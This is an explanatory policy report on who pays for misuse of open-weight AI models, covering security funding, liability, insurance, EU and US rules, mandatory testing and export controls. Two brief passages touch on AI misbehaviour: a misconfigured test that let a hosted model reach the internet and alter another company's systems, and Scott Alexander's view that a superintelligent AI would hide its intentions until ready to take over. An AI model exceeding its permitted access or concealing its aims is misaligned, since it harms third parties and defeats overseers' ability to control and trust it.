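Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June to see whether Mythos Preview deserved its reputation. It combined scores from several hacking tests into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The improvement was clearer in exploiting flaws than in finding them, where the practical gain was uncertain. If that gain was small, some of Glasswing's discoveries may have come from free credits and concentrated attention, and defenders could have made them with an older model.

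The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, considers the backlog of unrepaired flaws a major risk, yet Glasswing offered up to $25 in credits for every dollar of cash. Coopersmith noted that Anthropic's reports up to 22 May covered 281 open-source projects. If those projects had shared all $4 million of the cash equally, each would have received about $14,000, well below the €50,000 minimum for a contract from Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund. The credits also cost Anthropic less than their listed value if its prices include a profit.

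Glasswing helped directly against fraud in at least one case. Anthropic reports that the model helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. The customer was protected whether or not the criminal used AI. A similar check might have saved the bookkeeper's 8,000 euros, if her bank had thought it worth the expense for such a small payment.

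### Where the money goes

The sums below are commitments for security and online safety, not measures of harm prevented.

| Who pays | What for | Amount | When announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Use of Mythos Preview in Project Glasswing | Up to $100 million in credits | April 2026 |
| Anthropic | Open-source security organisations | $4 million | April 2026 |
| Seven donors, through the Linux Foundation | Open-source security | $12.5 million | March 2026 |
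| Companies and foundations, through ROOST | Free tools against harmful material online | More than $27 million over four years | February 2025 |

Anthropic was one of the seven donors in March, so its contributions may partly overlap.

Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST) is a non-profit that gives websites free software for finding and handling harmful material. One of its early priorities is child safety, an area where the evidence of harm from open models is among the strongest. ROOST receives just under $7 million a year, less than the estimated $8.4 million cost of computing for gpt-oss-120b.

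Governments also pay for defences in less visible ways. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a competition to build AI systems that find and repair software flaws, and released the tools as open source. Truth on the Market argues that free tools like these may be the only affordable way to protect billions of devices.

These sums are small compared with what the leading companies spend on their models. Interconnects refers to Anthropic's "billion dollar budgets" for training data, and one billion dollars is 250 times the cash Anthropic gave to open-source security through Glasswing. None of the money in the table pays for durable safeguards in open-weight models. Most of it goes to software security, where flaws would also harm the donors.

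### Why a government might pay alone

In March 2025, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues published *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* with the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative. They argue that free riding holds back safety work by countries as well as companies, and ask whether lessons from climate change, nuclear safety and public health could help fund AI safety.

But a country can sometimes gain enough from safety research to pay for it alone. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for those with enough at stake to provide a public good whatever others do. The large cloud company that repaired the shared library was in this position. Suppose $20 million of research would produce a safeguard that prevents $1 billion of harm worldwide. A country facing 5% of that harm would save $50 million, so it should pay even if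 nobody else does. A country facing 1% would save only $10 million, so it would need partners.

Governments are better placed than users or developers to pay for preventing misuse, because they represent the victims, who pay taxes and vote but have no influence over a model's developer.

Blomquist and colleagues identify three difficulties. If everyone is responsible for safety, the companies and countries that build the most powerful models may escape blame. Safety research can also make models more capable, so sharing it freely may spread dangerous abilities. For example, a tool that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. Finally, safety requirements could keep poorer countries from using AI to develop.

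The report offers a research agenda instead of policies. It doesn't estimate the cost of safety work or propose how to divide that cost, and it covers AI safety in general, not open weights. It helps explain why money is short, but a finance ministry would still need to know which safety work to fund.

### Which arrangements can free riders escape?

Public grants are a good way to fund the invention of safeguards, because taxpayers can't opt out and a government can require researchers to publish their results. Other countries benefit without paying, but the research is no less useful to the country that funded it. Grants do little to get safeguards adopted, though, because a developer can read about a good filter and decide not to use it.

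Industry pools are suited to defences their members need themselves, such as repairs to shared libraries. They do little about harm that falls only on people outside the pool, and any company can use the repaired code without joining.

A pool can reduce free riding by making every contribution depend on the others. The ten open developers would each gain $0.4 million from a $1.2 million safeguard that made restrictions less likely. If each promised to pay $0.12 million on condition that all ten did, each would come out $0.28 million ahead, and one refusal would cancel the plan. But the other nine could still profitably fund the safeguard without the tenth, at about $0.13 million each, so a developer that expects them to do so has a reason to refuse.

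A government can make safety work a condition of access to public computing. Suppose it offers a developer $3 million of computing time for building in a safeguard that costs the developer $1.2 million. The developer gains $1.8 million by accepting, even if it bears none of the harm from misuse (χ = 0). If somebody checks the model before release, the developer can't get the computing time without doing the safety work.

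| Arrangement | Who can escape it? | What is it best for? |
|---|---|---|
| Public grants | Other countries, and developers that ignore the results | Inventing safeguards |
| Industry pools | Any company that doesn't join | Defending software that the members use |
| Conditions on public computing | Developers that have enough computing of their own | Getting smaller developers to adopt safeguards |

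Safety conditions on access to public computing would work best for universities, start-ups and non-profits such as EleutherAI. They would have little influence on the developers of the most capable open models, who already have enough computing to train them. Unless the law required the safety work, these developers could decline the public computing and publish an unprotected model.

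## Which rules would make developers bear more of the cost of misuse?

A law can make developers pay for misuse after it happens, oblige them to do safety work before a release, or give duties to other companies, such as the websites that distribute models. Three questions help in comparing such laws:

- Does the law raise χ, the fraction of the harm to others that a developer bears?
- Does it reach small developers and developers abroad?
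- Can developers still publish models that do more good than harm?

### Why making the injurer pay can work

If courts made every developer pay for all the harm people did with its model, χ would be 1, and the developer would treat that harm like any other cost. The amount it paid would depend on the harm, unlike the fixed charge, which prevented the release of a helpful medical model but not of a harmful hacking one. The medical model earns $3 million and does $2 million of harm, so under full liability its developer would make $1 million by publishing. The hacking model earns $30 million and does $60 million of harm, so its developer would lose $30 million by publishing and would keep the weights private.

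Full liability can still stop good releases, because developers would pay for the harm but couldn't collect payment for the benefits. If the medical model earned only $1 million, its developer would not publish it, and other people would lose $20 million of benefits to avoid $2 million of harm. A negligence rule reduces this problem because the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A developer that built in every safeguard worth its cost would owe nothing for the remaining harm.

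Either way, the victim has to win a case and collect the money. As a rough guide, full liability makes the developer bear

χ = t × w × s

where t is the chance that the victim traces the harm to the model, w is the chance of then winning in court, and s is the share of the award that the developer can pay. Suppose t is 20%, w is 50% and the developer can pay in full. χ is then 10%, which is just too low to make the developer adopt the $1.2 million safeguard that prevents $10 million of harm. If the developer can pay only a quarter of the award, χ falls to 2.5%. For the bookkeeper, who will probably never learn which model wrote the email, t is close to zero, and a stricter law wouldn't change that.

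Lawsuits against a developer are harder to win when the harm involves a modified copy of its model. If someone removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result, a court may decide that this person, rather than the original developer, caused the harm. That seems fair if the safeguards were hard to remove, but less fair if the developer knew that removing them would take minutes.

Courts could compensate for untraced cases by awarding more in the traced ones. If victims trace one case in ten, awards of ten times the harm would restore the full incentive on average. But small developers that can't pay even ordinary damages couldn't pay these larger awards.

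### What insurance would add

A law could require developers to buy insurance before they publish weights. Suppose a start-up with $1 million in the bank publishes a model that has a 1% chance each year of causing a $500 million disaster. The expected harm is $5 million a year, but the start-up can pay at most $1 million, so its expected payment is $10,000 a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would cut the expected harm to other people by $2.5 million a year but save the start-up only $5,000.

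An insurer that covered the whole loss would have to charge at least $5 million a year, and could lower the price by about $2.5 million if the start-up adopted the safeguard. The start-up would then have nearly the same reason to adopt it as society does. But insurance only solves the problem of developers that can't pay. If victims can't trace the harm or win in court, the insurer has nothing to pay out and no reason to charge much.

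Insurance would also be hard to price. Insurers have hardly any record of AI disasters and would have to rely on hypothetical ones. They also couldn't charge more for riskier customers, as they do with young drivers, because the developer of an open-weight model doesn't know who its users are. If insurers responded by charging everyone a high price, start-ups and non-profits that give their models away might have to stop. Limiting the requirement to the most capable models would reduce this risk.

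### Should volunteers be liable?

*Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) argues that people who give software away should be liable for carelessness. This view is unusual, and Choi cites a review of legal scholarship in which no article endorsed making open-source developers liable. Choi's article is about code, not AI models, but much of its reasoning applies to both.

Choi compares donated code with donated food and blood, where charity reduces donors' liability but does not remove it. A 1996 US law protects people who donate apparently wholesome food in good faith, unless they are grossly negligent or cause harm intentionally. Nearly all US states rule out strict liability (liability without fault) for contaminated blood, but allow patients to sue for negligence.

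Choi proposes making people who contribute code liable for negligence, even though many are "judgment-proof", meaning they have no assets or are beyond the court's reach. Sites that host code, such as GitHub, would also be liable for negligence. Choi expects this to work better than suing scattered contributors, because a large central site can do some of the checking more cheaply than anyone else. Researchers would have a safe harbour if they shared their code on separate research-only platforms. A similar rule could work for model weights, giving registered researchers access to models that the general public could not download.

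The history of blood donation also shows a weakness of negligence rules. Many courts judged blood banks by the normal practice of their profession. According to one of Choi's sources, a cheap way to remove hepatitis B from plasma existed in the late 1960s, but blood banks did not commonly use it until the early 1980s. Judging AI developers by normal practice would require little of them now. In the survey by Casper and colleagues, none of the ten technical reports mentioned training a model to resist the removal of its safeguards, so a developer that skipped this work could argue that it had followed normal practice.

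The usual case for exempting volunteers is that lawsuits would drive them away. *Questioning the Conventional Wisdom on Liability and Open Source Software* (Meyers and Gibert, 2024) considers this view rational, since volunteers maintain many critical projects and are already overstretched. A volunteer earns little or nothing from the work, so even a small risk of paying damages can outweigh the reward. The European Union's 2024 directive on product liability counts software as a product but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

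Choi replies that there is already too much low-quality code and too few skilled people to maintain it, so discouraging casual amateurs could raise standards. But the people who maintained OpenSSL before Heartbleed lacked time and money, and the threat of a lawsuit would not have provided either.

Meyers and Gibert would make an exception for malicious developers like Jia Tan, who hid the backdoor in XZ Utils. They knew of no legal case against anyone linked to malicious open-source packages. The same distinction would make sense for AI, separating a hobbyist who accidentally weakens a model's refusals while adapting it to Welsh from someone who removes the refusals and advertises the result to fraudsters.

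They also doubt that liability would lead software companies to invest in open source. Companies might instead write more of their own code or let staff use only approved packages. In AI, businesses might similarly limit themselves to models from a few large developers. Small developers would then lose users, and fraudsters would still use whichever models they wanted.

Liability rules that exempted volunteers would still cover most of the dangerous capability, because companies publish the most capable open-weight models. But many of these companies are Chinese, and an American or European court may be unable to collect from them. In that case, liability would fall mainly on developers such as Nvidia and OpenAI, which have money and can be made to pay. AI Frontiers adds that under an exemption for cheap models, a developer whose model grows past the limit suddenly faces uncertain liability.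 A company can deal with that more easily if it has kept control of its model than if it has published it.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers whether or not a victim sues. These duties depend mainly on how a developer licenses a model and how much computing went into training it. A model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, audio, images or video, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. It may count as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations or if it meets certain other criteria.

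| Type of general-purpose model | Main duties of the developer |
|---|---|
| Open-source, without systemic risk | Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data |
| Hosted or under a restrictive licence, without systemic risk | The same, plus technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model |
| With systemic risk, whether open or not | All of these, plus notifying the European Commission, assessing and reducing the risks, and keeping the model secure |

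Publishing weights is not enough to qualify for the open-source exemption. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* explains that a model loses the exemption if its licence forbids commercial use or requires companies with many users to get a further licence. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that open-source models with systemic risk must meet the additional safety duties.

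The threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a crude measure of danger. If the chips that trained the larger gpt-oss model ran at 40% of their maximum speed for a total of 2.1 million chip-hours, they performed about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the threshold. OpenAI thought this model worth testing for whether it could help someone make biological weapons, yet it would not be subject to the strictest European duties unless the Commission applied its other criteria. As developers learn to get more ability from the same amount of computing, more such models will fall below the threshold.

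The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand information, examine models, order developers to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A developer that sees a 10% chance of a €15 million fine expects to lose €1.5 million, more than the cost of a €1.2 million safeguard. The office can fine a developer for neglecting its duties without first tracing a crime to the model, which is the main advantage of regulation over liability when misuse leaves few traces.

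The Act applies to foreign developers that offer models in Europe. But if a company has no European office or customers, a fine may be as hard for the AI Office to collect as damages would be for a court. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, people who adapt a model take on a developer's duties only if they change it significantly, which spares most hobbyists.

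In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act, postponing most of its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 or later. From 2 December, the amendment also banned AI systems for making realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. National Law Review notes that other laws already covered such conduct, but the ban gives AI regulators a direct basis for action. The ban should help against people who offer specialised deepfake tools, but it is less clear how far it applies to the developer of a general image model that others have adapted.

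### California's SB 53 and the federal review

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. They must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law protects employees who report dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

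SB 53 has no exemption for open weights, but it lets the developer decide whether to release them. It raises the developer's share of misuse costs, χ, mainly through publicity and by giving future victims documents to use in court. The law defines "catastrophic" as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident, so ten thousand separate invoice frauds would not qualify.

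Open models seem to be entirely exempt at the federal level. In August 2026, the Trump administration discussed with AI companies a framework for testing models before release. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework asked only the makers of closed American models with the strongest hacking ability to submit them. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The review is voluntary, although executives told Ramkumar that skipping it would be risky.

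### Should governments test every sufficiently capable model?

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that the exemption for open-weight models makes no sense. An outside testing company set up a hacking test wrongly, which let Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet and alter another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that plan should excuse Meta from testing it just as rigorously. Anthropic has also called for mandatory testing of capable models, both open and closed.

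A common objection is that wrongdoers can remove an open model's safeguards, so they won't use the version that passed the test. MacCarthy answers that people can also defeat the safeguards of hosted models. That is true but not very persuasive, since a hosted model's provider may notice and close the account. A better answer is to do what OpenAI did with gpt-oss, which was to train a version for harmful tasks and test that. If that version is too dangerous, the ordinary version's refusals shouldn't count for much.

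Testing affects developers only if a bad result has consequences. MacCarthy wants a ban on models that fail. This would give a developer a strong incentive to make its model pass, even if the developer bore none of the harm from misuse (χ = 0). Suppose a company expects to earn $30 million by publishing a model that would fail the test, and that removing the dangerous ability would cost $5 million. It would spend the $5 million to keep the other $25 million.

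Testers' mistakes would do harm whether they passed a dangerous model or blocked a harmless one. Suppose testers examine 100 models a year, five of which are dangerous, and judge each one correctly 90% of the time. On average, they would block 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 harmless ones. Testing only the most capable models would reduce the number of harmless ones blocked, and so would allowing appeals to a second group of testers. DeepSeek already examines its own models more closely when they would match or beat the strongest open ones, and a government could use a similar rule.

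American courts might also object on free speech grounds. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) writes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing system protect free speech either way. Choi notes that US courts have protected source code when people publish it to communicate ideas. A requirement to test and report is probably easier to defend in court than a power to forbid publication.

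AI Frontiers opposes restrictions based on uncertain evidence, but would accept requiring developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with the government and document their decision. It agrees with MacCarthy about testing but not about bans. A testing requirement without a ban would be easier to pass and would produce much of the evidence both sides say is missing.

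Governments could also reward developers for releasing tested models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes offering American companies an exemption from competition law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. This would encourage useful releases, but it would not affect Chinese developers or American ones that don't want the exemption.

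### How exemptions change the decision to publish

If hosted models have duties that open ones don't, some developers will publish weights to avoid those duties. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) analyses this incentive as a game between two companies. A "generalist" develops a general-purpose model and a "specialist" adapts it to a particular use, such as medicine. Before they begin, a regulator sets the openness threshold θ that a model must meet to count as open-source, and a penalty p, which is the cost of the extra duties for models below θ.

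The game has three steps:

1. The companies agree on δ, the share of revenue that the generalist would receive if the model were fully closed.
2. The generalist chooses how open to make the model, on a scale from 0 (closed) to 1 (everything public). This choice is ω.
3. The specialist decides how much to improve the model, from its initial performance α₀ to a final level α₁.

Revenue equals α₁. The generalist tries to maximise

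(εω + δ(1 − ω)) × α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − penalty

where the penalty is p if ω is below θ, and zero otherwise. As the generalist opens the model, it gives up fees (δ) and gains reputation (ε). It also spends more on documenting and releasing the model (α₀ω) and less on running it for customers, which costs c per unit of performance.

Qiu and colleagues show that the generalist keeps the model closed and accepts the penalty if

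p < θ × (α₀ + (δ − ε − c) × α₁)

If α₀ and α₁ are both about 1, δ is 0.5, ε is 0.1 and c is 0.01, the right-hand side is about 1.39 × θ. If the regulator sets the threshold halfway along the scale (θ = 0.5), the penalty must be about 0.7, or 70% of the revenue, to change the generalist's decision. A smaller penalty costs the generalist money but doesn't make the model more open.

The effect of regulation depends on how good the model is initially. If it is weak, the right threshold and penalty can leave both companies better off, because the generalist opens the model and the specialist improves it a great deal. If it is strong, regulation can at best move money from the generalist to the specialist. A very high threshold and penalty together can make the generalist withdraw the model.

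Qiu and colleagues' game includes no victims of misuse, so when they find that a rule makes everyone better off, they mean only two companies. They generally treat openness and performance as good, and acknowledge that a real regulator would also have to consider safety.

Counting the effects on outsiders can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a developer would earn $10 million by hosting a model and $8 million by publishing it, and that safety duties cost $3 million. If the duties apply either way, hosting earns $7 million and publishing earns $5 million, so the developer hosts. If open models are exempt, publishing earns $8 million against $7 million for hosting, so the developer publishes. If the release then does outsiders $20 million more harm than good, the exemption has caused that loss.

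Exempting all open models works like giving every release the same subsidy, whether the model helps doctors or hackers. The EU limits this problem by withdrawing most of its exemption from models with systemic risk. The American review, as reported, exempts open models however capable they are. Such an exemption favours publication in the cases where testing would be most useful, though few companies would give away a valuable model just to avoid a test.

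### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Lawyers and economists often argue that the duty to prevent a harm should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", whoever can prevent it at the lowest cost. That may not be the developer. Suppose fraudsters steal $10 million a year with the help of open models. A safeguard in the models costs $1.2 million and prevents $5 million of the fraud, because some fraudsters get round it. Having banks check the name of whoever receives a payment costs $1.6 million and prevents $8 million, whichever model the fraudsters use, so it prevents more fraud per dollar spent.

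The banks' check prevents more fraud than the safeguard and costs less per dollar saved. Once the check is in place, $2 million of fraud remains. The safeguard would prevent about $1 million of that but cost $1.2 million, so requiring both would waste money, at least for this type of harm. But banks may have no reason to act if customers bear the losses. Anderson's evidence on cash machines suggests that banks prevent more fraud when they are responsible for it.

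**Hosting sites.** Choi suggests that large sites should verify contributors' identities and scan code for known flaws. A site that hosts models could similarly refuse files made to produce sexual images of a particular person. Civitai's ban on models of real people seems to have made such models harder to find, although users saved thousands of copies.

MacCarthy points out that American law can reach Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, so a ban on a dangerous model would at least limit it to covert channels. That could stop opportunists, though it would not stop a spy agency.

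Some US officials have suggested restricting Chinese models specifically. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) compares China's free models to Huawei's telecoms strategy of making customers dependent on the technology sold around the product. Such dependence is a different concern from misuse. In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues for judging Chinese models by the same safety tests as any others. That approach is clearly better for preventing misuse, since a fraudster can do as much damage with an American model as with an equally capable Chinese one.

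In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that required a licence for giving any foreign person access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026). If Anthropic had published the models' weights, it could not have switched off the copies people had downloaded.

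Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right points in the chain. The publication of weights looks like the wrong point. Just Security argues that controls there would require developers to identify everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access while doing little about domestic misuse. Such controls also wouldn't bind foreign developers, and Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are already Chinese. Schiffer (2026) argues in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI.

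Chips are easier to control than model weights because nobody can copy them. A US rule of January 2025 covered advanced chips and the weights of some closed models, but excluded published weights, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Restricting chips can slow the training of large foreign models and limit who can run them, but it doesn't stop a fraudster from running a small model on a laptop. It also gives foreign developers no reason to add safeguards, because the restriction applies whether or not they do.

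**DNA orders.** Someone who wants to build a virus from instructions usually needs custom-made DNA. The company that makes it can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This works regardless of which model, if any, gave the advice. Many suppliers already screen orders voluntarily, but a buyer needs to find only one that doesn't. A legal duty to screen would remove that option within a country and would cost the developers and honest users of open models nothing.

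A badly designed rule can also backfire in biology. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that American export rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the danger.

| Rule | Does it raise χ? | Does it reach foreign and small developers? | Does it preserve beneficial releases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for negligence | Yes, if victims can trace the harm | Poorly; some can't pay and others are out of reach | Mostly, because careful developers owe nothing |
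| Compulsory insurance | Yes, for developers that couldn't otherwise pay | Small ones; foreign ones only if hosts demand proof of cover | Only if insurers can estimate the risk |
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | Yes, through fines | Foreign ones with business in Europe; small ones rarely | Yes, since most open models are exempt from them |
| Mandatory testing with a ban on models that fail | Not directly, but it makes release depend on safety | Yes, if hosts and cloud companies enforce it | Depends on how accurate the tests are |
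| Duties for hosting sites | Only slightly | Yes, if they use the large sites | Yes, if the sites remove only harmful files |
| Export controls on weights | No | Foreign ones, no | No |
| Screening of DNA orders | No, but it prevents harm directly | It doesn't need to | Yes |

### Before or after the first serious incident?

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, Scott Alexander predicts that open weights will probably prove unsustainable in the long run, but advises people who worry about AI not to campaign against them now. He argues that voters and politicians dislike preparing for disasters but react strongly once one has begun, so campaigners should save their influence for dangers where the first warning would come too late. He includes a takeover by superintelligent AI among these dangers, because such a system would hide its intentions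 until it was ready.

Alexander thinks misuse of open weights would give more warning. Criminals might do billions of dollars of damage by hacking, but the government would step in long before the internet collapsed. He notes that the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of biological incidents not involving states is zero. AI would make biological attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so he expects a small attack to prompt a ban before a huge one became possible. He also thinks open weights could protect people's independence from large companies, and that their supporters deserve a chance to show that defenders can cope.

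Alexander himself raises the best counterargument, which is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one between the two stages. If that interval lasts 18 months and attempts happen once every two years on average, the chance of no attempt, and so no warning, is about 47% (e^(−0.75)). He expects AI to make attempts more common as well as more deadly. If it doubled their rate, the chance of no warning would fall to 22%, but if investigators recognised AI's part in only half of those attempts, the chance would return to 47%.

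The other main objection is that nobody can withdraw published weights. A ban after the first attack would stop later releases, but the attacker's model and every other model published before the ban would still be available. This may be tolerable for hacking, because companies can patch their software and old models gradually become less useful. But a model that could help someone make a deadly virus would remain dangerous until a vaccine or treatment had reached most people.

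Delaying a release for safety testing also has a cost. Suppose a model would bring outsiders $4 million in benefits a month, and six more months of testing would reveal whether it could cause a $500 million disaster. The delay would cost $24 million, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of such a disaster is above about 5%. The risk from a model with exceptional ability in biology could easily exceed that threshold, while the risk from one that is slightly better at writing emails rarely would.

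Alexander's view of politics also suggests a reason for supporters of open weights to want some rules now. He expects a government in panic to "ban everything", which would stop helpful releases along with harmful ones. Breaking Defense (2026) similarly warns that a major terrorist attack using AI could lead to unpredictable and heavy-handed regulation, including limits on distributing models. If legislators had already agreed on a test and a threshold, they would have a more precise option.

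Deciding in advance what should count as a warning would help. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack, and makes nine predictions that events could prove wrong. A law could similarly impose restrictions only after a defined event, such as an attack that investigators trace to an open-weight model.

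Alexander doesn't object to early policies that are good for other reasons, even if they incidentally burden open developers. Screening DNA orders would qualify easily, since it guards against attackers who never use AI and doesn't stop anyone from publishing a model.
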